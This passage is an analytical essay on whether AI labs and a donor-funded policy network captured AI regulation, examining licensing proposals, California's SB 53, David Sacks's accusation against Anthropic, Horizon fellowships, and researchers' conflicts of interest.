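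Money and staff also connected the companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, to be paid in stages, and Google had also invested in it. Among the companies in the first table, Alibaba and Moonshot had the fewest such links, but they also worked under different laws and had their own commercial reasons for publishing weights. We therefore can't infer from their lack of frameworks what Meta or Amazon would have done if the researchers had never existed.

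Companies also learn from one another. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, so a member can adopt an idea from Anthropic without reading the research behind it. Stelling and colleagues warn that the whole industry could lower its standards because several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that governments had not yet put anything durable in place of these pledges.

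## Was this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns public policy to its own advantage at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy that goes against the public interest. By that definition, lobbying isn't capture if it fails or if the law it supports is good for the public.

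In the classic form of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies support strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers find them harder to meet. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which companies keep the rules weak or stop anyone from enforcing them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know less than those companies turn to them for advice.

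Critics say that labs used the governance research to shut out rivals, that a small network of donors narrowed the debate in Washington, and that researchers lost their independence by working with the companies they studied. Only the first would be regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, because donors can distort policy without having a company to protect, and researchers can lose their independence without any law changing.

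### Did the labs want to shut out rivals?

In October 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were proposing licences for advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Her comments appeared in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), an investigation of Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies that already had vast resources and give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems, because the rules wouldn't apply to them.

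Raji and Levine seem to have had different competitors in mind. A start-up building a small medical chatbot would never need a frontier licence, so Levine is right that the rule would cost it nothing. A start-up trying to overtake OpenAI would need one, and OpenAI has more reason to fear that start-up. A $10 million licensing cost, for example, would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 1% to that of a $1 billion run.

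In a paper that discussed licensing, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation can make incumbents more powerful and that its designers should actively work against this. They also listed capture among the risks of their own proposals, since rules based on advice from private companies may favour those companies. They suggested involving many interest groups in rule-making, relying on independent experts, and making officials wait before joining a company they have regulated. Legislators were free to ignore these suggestions, but OpenAI employees were among the paper's main authors, and a company planning to use licences against its rivals would have had little reason to let them publicise the danger.

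The labs also did little to get the licences that were supposed to protect them. Jack Clark of Anthropic tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI did ask for licensing, but a year later it fought SB 1047, a much weaker measure. By Raji's reasoning, OpenAI should have welcomed the bill, because a challenger at the frontier would have found the safety plans and audits harder to afford. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, an AI Now Institute publication critical of the industry's influence on AI policy, notes that large parts of the tech industry fought even this narrow bill as hard as they could.

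Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed American and European policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Companies' use of AI policy against competitors came up in only 3 of the 17 interviews, and two of those three experts doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said that AI companies had no position to defend because they hadn't yet successfully commercialised their products. The second reason is now out of date, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

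Even some opponents of regulation doubt that the big companies want new barriers to competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because companies might capture it, but it concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new ones to keep competitors out.

There is better evidence that companies have tried to weaken rules, using methods that don't require a theory about catastrophic risk. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mapped how AI companies interfere with regulation. Their methods include lobbying, political donations, jobs for former policymakers, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers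 and lawmakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The study also found public officials who owned shares in companies they were supposed to regulate.

A former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks the government to write its existing practices into law, so that it has little new to do while its competitors have to catch up. The transparency laws in California and New York fit this description fairly well. But California's strictest duties apply only to developers with large revenues, so the competitors that have to catch up are companies like Meta and xAI.

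### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture came from David Sacks at the White House. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after California's SB 53 became law, he posted that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

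Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. But agreeing with the administration on other subjects doesn't answer Sacks's accusation, because a company can do that and still want rules that hurt its competitors.

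A better answer to Sacks is that SB 53 spares start-ups whose models stay below its compute threshold and doesn't require anyone to get approval before releasing a model. He would have a stronger case if fifty states passed fifty different laws, since Anthropic can afford more lawyers than a start-up can, but Anthropic has repeatedly asked for a single federal standard. Chip export controls fit his theory better because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. However, the government adopted them before Anthropic had released a product, and his complaint was about state regulation.

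Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 that business leaders' accusations of capture often seem to serve their own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own reasons to prefer light rules for start-ups. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, but having an interest doesn't make either of them wrong.

The public evidence supports only the conclusion that labs have favoured rules they could easily meet and resisted many of the others. It doesn't show that they used the governance research to keep competitors out, and Congress never passed the licensing law that might have done so. Internal messages could change that conclusion if, for example, executives had discussed licences as a way to slow down a particular rival. It would also suggest regulatory capture if a lab lobbied for a rule with high fixed costs and opposed exemptions for smaller companies. Anthropic's 2026 federal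 proposal instead included financial tests that would exempt most start-ups.

### Did a few donors narrow the debate?

Most of Politico's investigation concerned people placed in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022", pays technology specialists to work temporarily in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 US law allows nonprofits to do this. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

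By October 2023, according to Bordelon, Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, and wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the senator's licensing plan.

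The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. By the time of the report, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, as well as others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Many later received offers of full-time government jobs. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

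The network also circulated a licensing plan before OpenAI publicly asked for one. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND told Politico that the document wasn't final and that funders don't influence its conclusions. Altman testified four weeks after the email, and nothing in the article shows that he had seen the proposal. But some of the people advising Congress had evidently read about licences before he brought them up.

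Critics objected mainly to what this network left out. Raji feared that lawmakers would neglect the harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation, and threats to privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might pass only one AI law before losing interest. If so, the time senators spent on human extinction would leave less for other problems. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in fellows drafting laws on subjects where their funders might gain.

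Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said that sharing its interest in "global catastrophic risks" was something the fellowship would consider in candidates. In the same document, it said it valued ideological diversity. The fellows do disagree with one another, and according to the Examiner, some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation.

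Zwetsloot also argued that Congress needs its own experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. Anderljung and colleagues made the same point in their discussion of capture, and praised TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in congressional offices. A fellowship like Horizon's may therefore make Congress depend less on companies for expertise and more on a donor. The donor may give better advice, but voters can't remove the donor or the companies.

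### What studies of the network found

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. They described four ways the community develops and spreads ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre which hosted some of this research, noted that the community's members work throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organisations, so they still have a say in the global debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on the study. It warns that a close-knit community relying on trust and reputation could end up with too narrow a range of views, and recommends publishing enough of the underlying work for outsiders to challenge it.

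Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety with their work on tropical diseases and cultured meat. They argue that claims to scientific expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving in all three areas. They also found that effective altruists disagree about the movement's ambitions to direct research, which makes it harder to treat the network as having a single plan. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions outside universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

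The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the old idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to connect the donors to the companies. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. Similarly, sincere campaigners can persuade lawmakers that a technology is dangerous, and industry lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules to suit themselves. This could happen even if everyone at Open Philanthropy had excellent motives.

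These studies show how a small community got policymakers' attention, but they don't show that other subjects lost it. Biden's 2023 executive order covered civil rights, workers and privacy as well as dangerous models, and Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. The network also had to compete with industry, which hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In 15 of their 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way that companies influence policy. One of the companies' main arguments was that regulation would make America lose a race with China, which is nearly the opposite of what the researchers worried about catastrophe wanted Congress to hear.

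The donor network clearly had unusual access to the offices writing AI laws in 2023, and neither organisation was fully open with Politico about the money. Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when asked what share of Horizon's budget it provided. It is still unknown whether this access narrowed the debate, but a researcher could test this by comparing the bills, hearings and letters of offices that hosted a fellow with those of offices that asked for one and didn't get one. Comparing the host offices with Congress as a whole would be misleading, because an office that wants an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. If the host offices dropped work on bias or privacy after their fellows arrived and the other offices didn't, the critics would have strong evidence.

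### Did the researchers lose their independence?

Bordelon reported several financial and personal ties between the funders and the labs. The table adds Allan Dafoe's two roles, which GovAI disclosed itself.

| Person | Position | Tie to a lab | Safeguard or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Open Philanthropy's main donor | Took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic (2021) | Promised to put any returns into philanthropy |
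| Luke Muehlhauser | Senior officer for AI governance at Open Philanthropy | One of four members of Anthropic's board (2023) | Held no financial interest in Anthropic |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy (2023) | Married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Open Philanthropy disclosed their engagement in 2017 |
| Jason Matheny | President of RAND | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | RAND reviewed the post for conflicts |
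| Allan Dafoe | Chair of GovAI's advisory board | Employee of Google DeepMind | GovAI's director made the final decisions |

Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI. In 2016, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI the following year. Levine said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

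He may well be right about their motives. Moskovitz's promise keeps him from personally getting richer from Anthropic, but he still has a conflict because his philanthropy can give away more if the company is worth more. At Anthropic's November 2026 valuation, each 1% of the company is worth $15 billion. The safeguards in the table are also mostly disclosure and leaving decisions to someone else. None stopped a funder's staff from sitting on the board of a lab whose regulation the funder was paying people to study.

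The main problem may be which researchers companies support, rather than money changing anyone's views. Experts brought up the capture of academics in 10 of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and some described researchers who relied on companies for funding or computing power. The former congressional staffer pointed out that a company doesn't have to pay anyone to change their mind, because it can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit it. This is hard to detect, since every researcher can honestly say that nobody influenced her. It also fits much of this history. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly for its shared views, and labs hired governance researchers who already believed that powerful AI was coming and that careful companies should build it.

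Working with labs probably affected at least one paper. Anderljung accepted milder recommendations in *Frontier AI Regulation* in exchange for a broad coalition, but readers couldn't tell which recommendations had been softened.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques partly as a form of legal influence, to hold off government oversight. If so, a researcher who helps a lab improve its tests may also be helping it argue that no law is needed. Both authors list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received one of Open Philanthropy's largest early grants, so that funding evidently didn't prevent the center's researchers from criticising the labs' safety work.

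### Critics from inside the network

Several people from the same circles have criticised the labs against their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the OpenAI employees who co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

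Miles Brundage was on better terms with OpenAI when he left that October. He said he wanted more freedom to publish, and that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day. He also said people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the financial conflicts of interest. His comments are awkward for anyone defending the joint papers, because he had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* while at OpenAI. His departure shows that he could still think independently, though by his own account this was harder inside the company.

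The largest public attack on a lab came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* wrote that the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation" and was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, led the effort and described the signatories as a rare coalition in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligent AI for decades. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also included people who want AI to develop faster, such as Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

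It is hard to describe a network as captured by Anthropic when an organisation it funded tried to embarrass Anthropic just before the largest share sale in history. But some of the critics had interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, a competitor, and one of xAI's co-founders also signed the statement. The signatories didn't specify in it which regulation was self-serving. Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that other critics complained that Anthropic had retreated from its promises on regulation. Sacks, by contrast, had accused it of promoting too much regulation.

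The harshest criticism has also tended to come from people who had left a lab or never worked closely with one. GovAI's researchers have been milder. Williams and Freund, for example, ended up defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, though they may have been persuaded by the arguments. To test whether ties to labs make researchers more lenient, someone could remove the company names from several safety frameworks and ask reviewers with and without such ties to grade them. Institutes could also publish any agreement that lets a lab see or change a paper before it comes out. Consistently higher grades from reviewers with ties, or a record of labs removing criticism, would support the accusation.

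The question will become more pressing if Anthropic's new wealth reaches the field. The company's employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares to charity. If 1% of that went to AI governance research, the field would receive $230 million, more than six times what Open Philanthropy gave FHI and GovAI together. The salaries of researchers who had never dealt with Anthropic could then depend on its share price.
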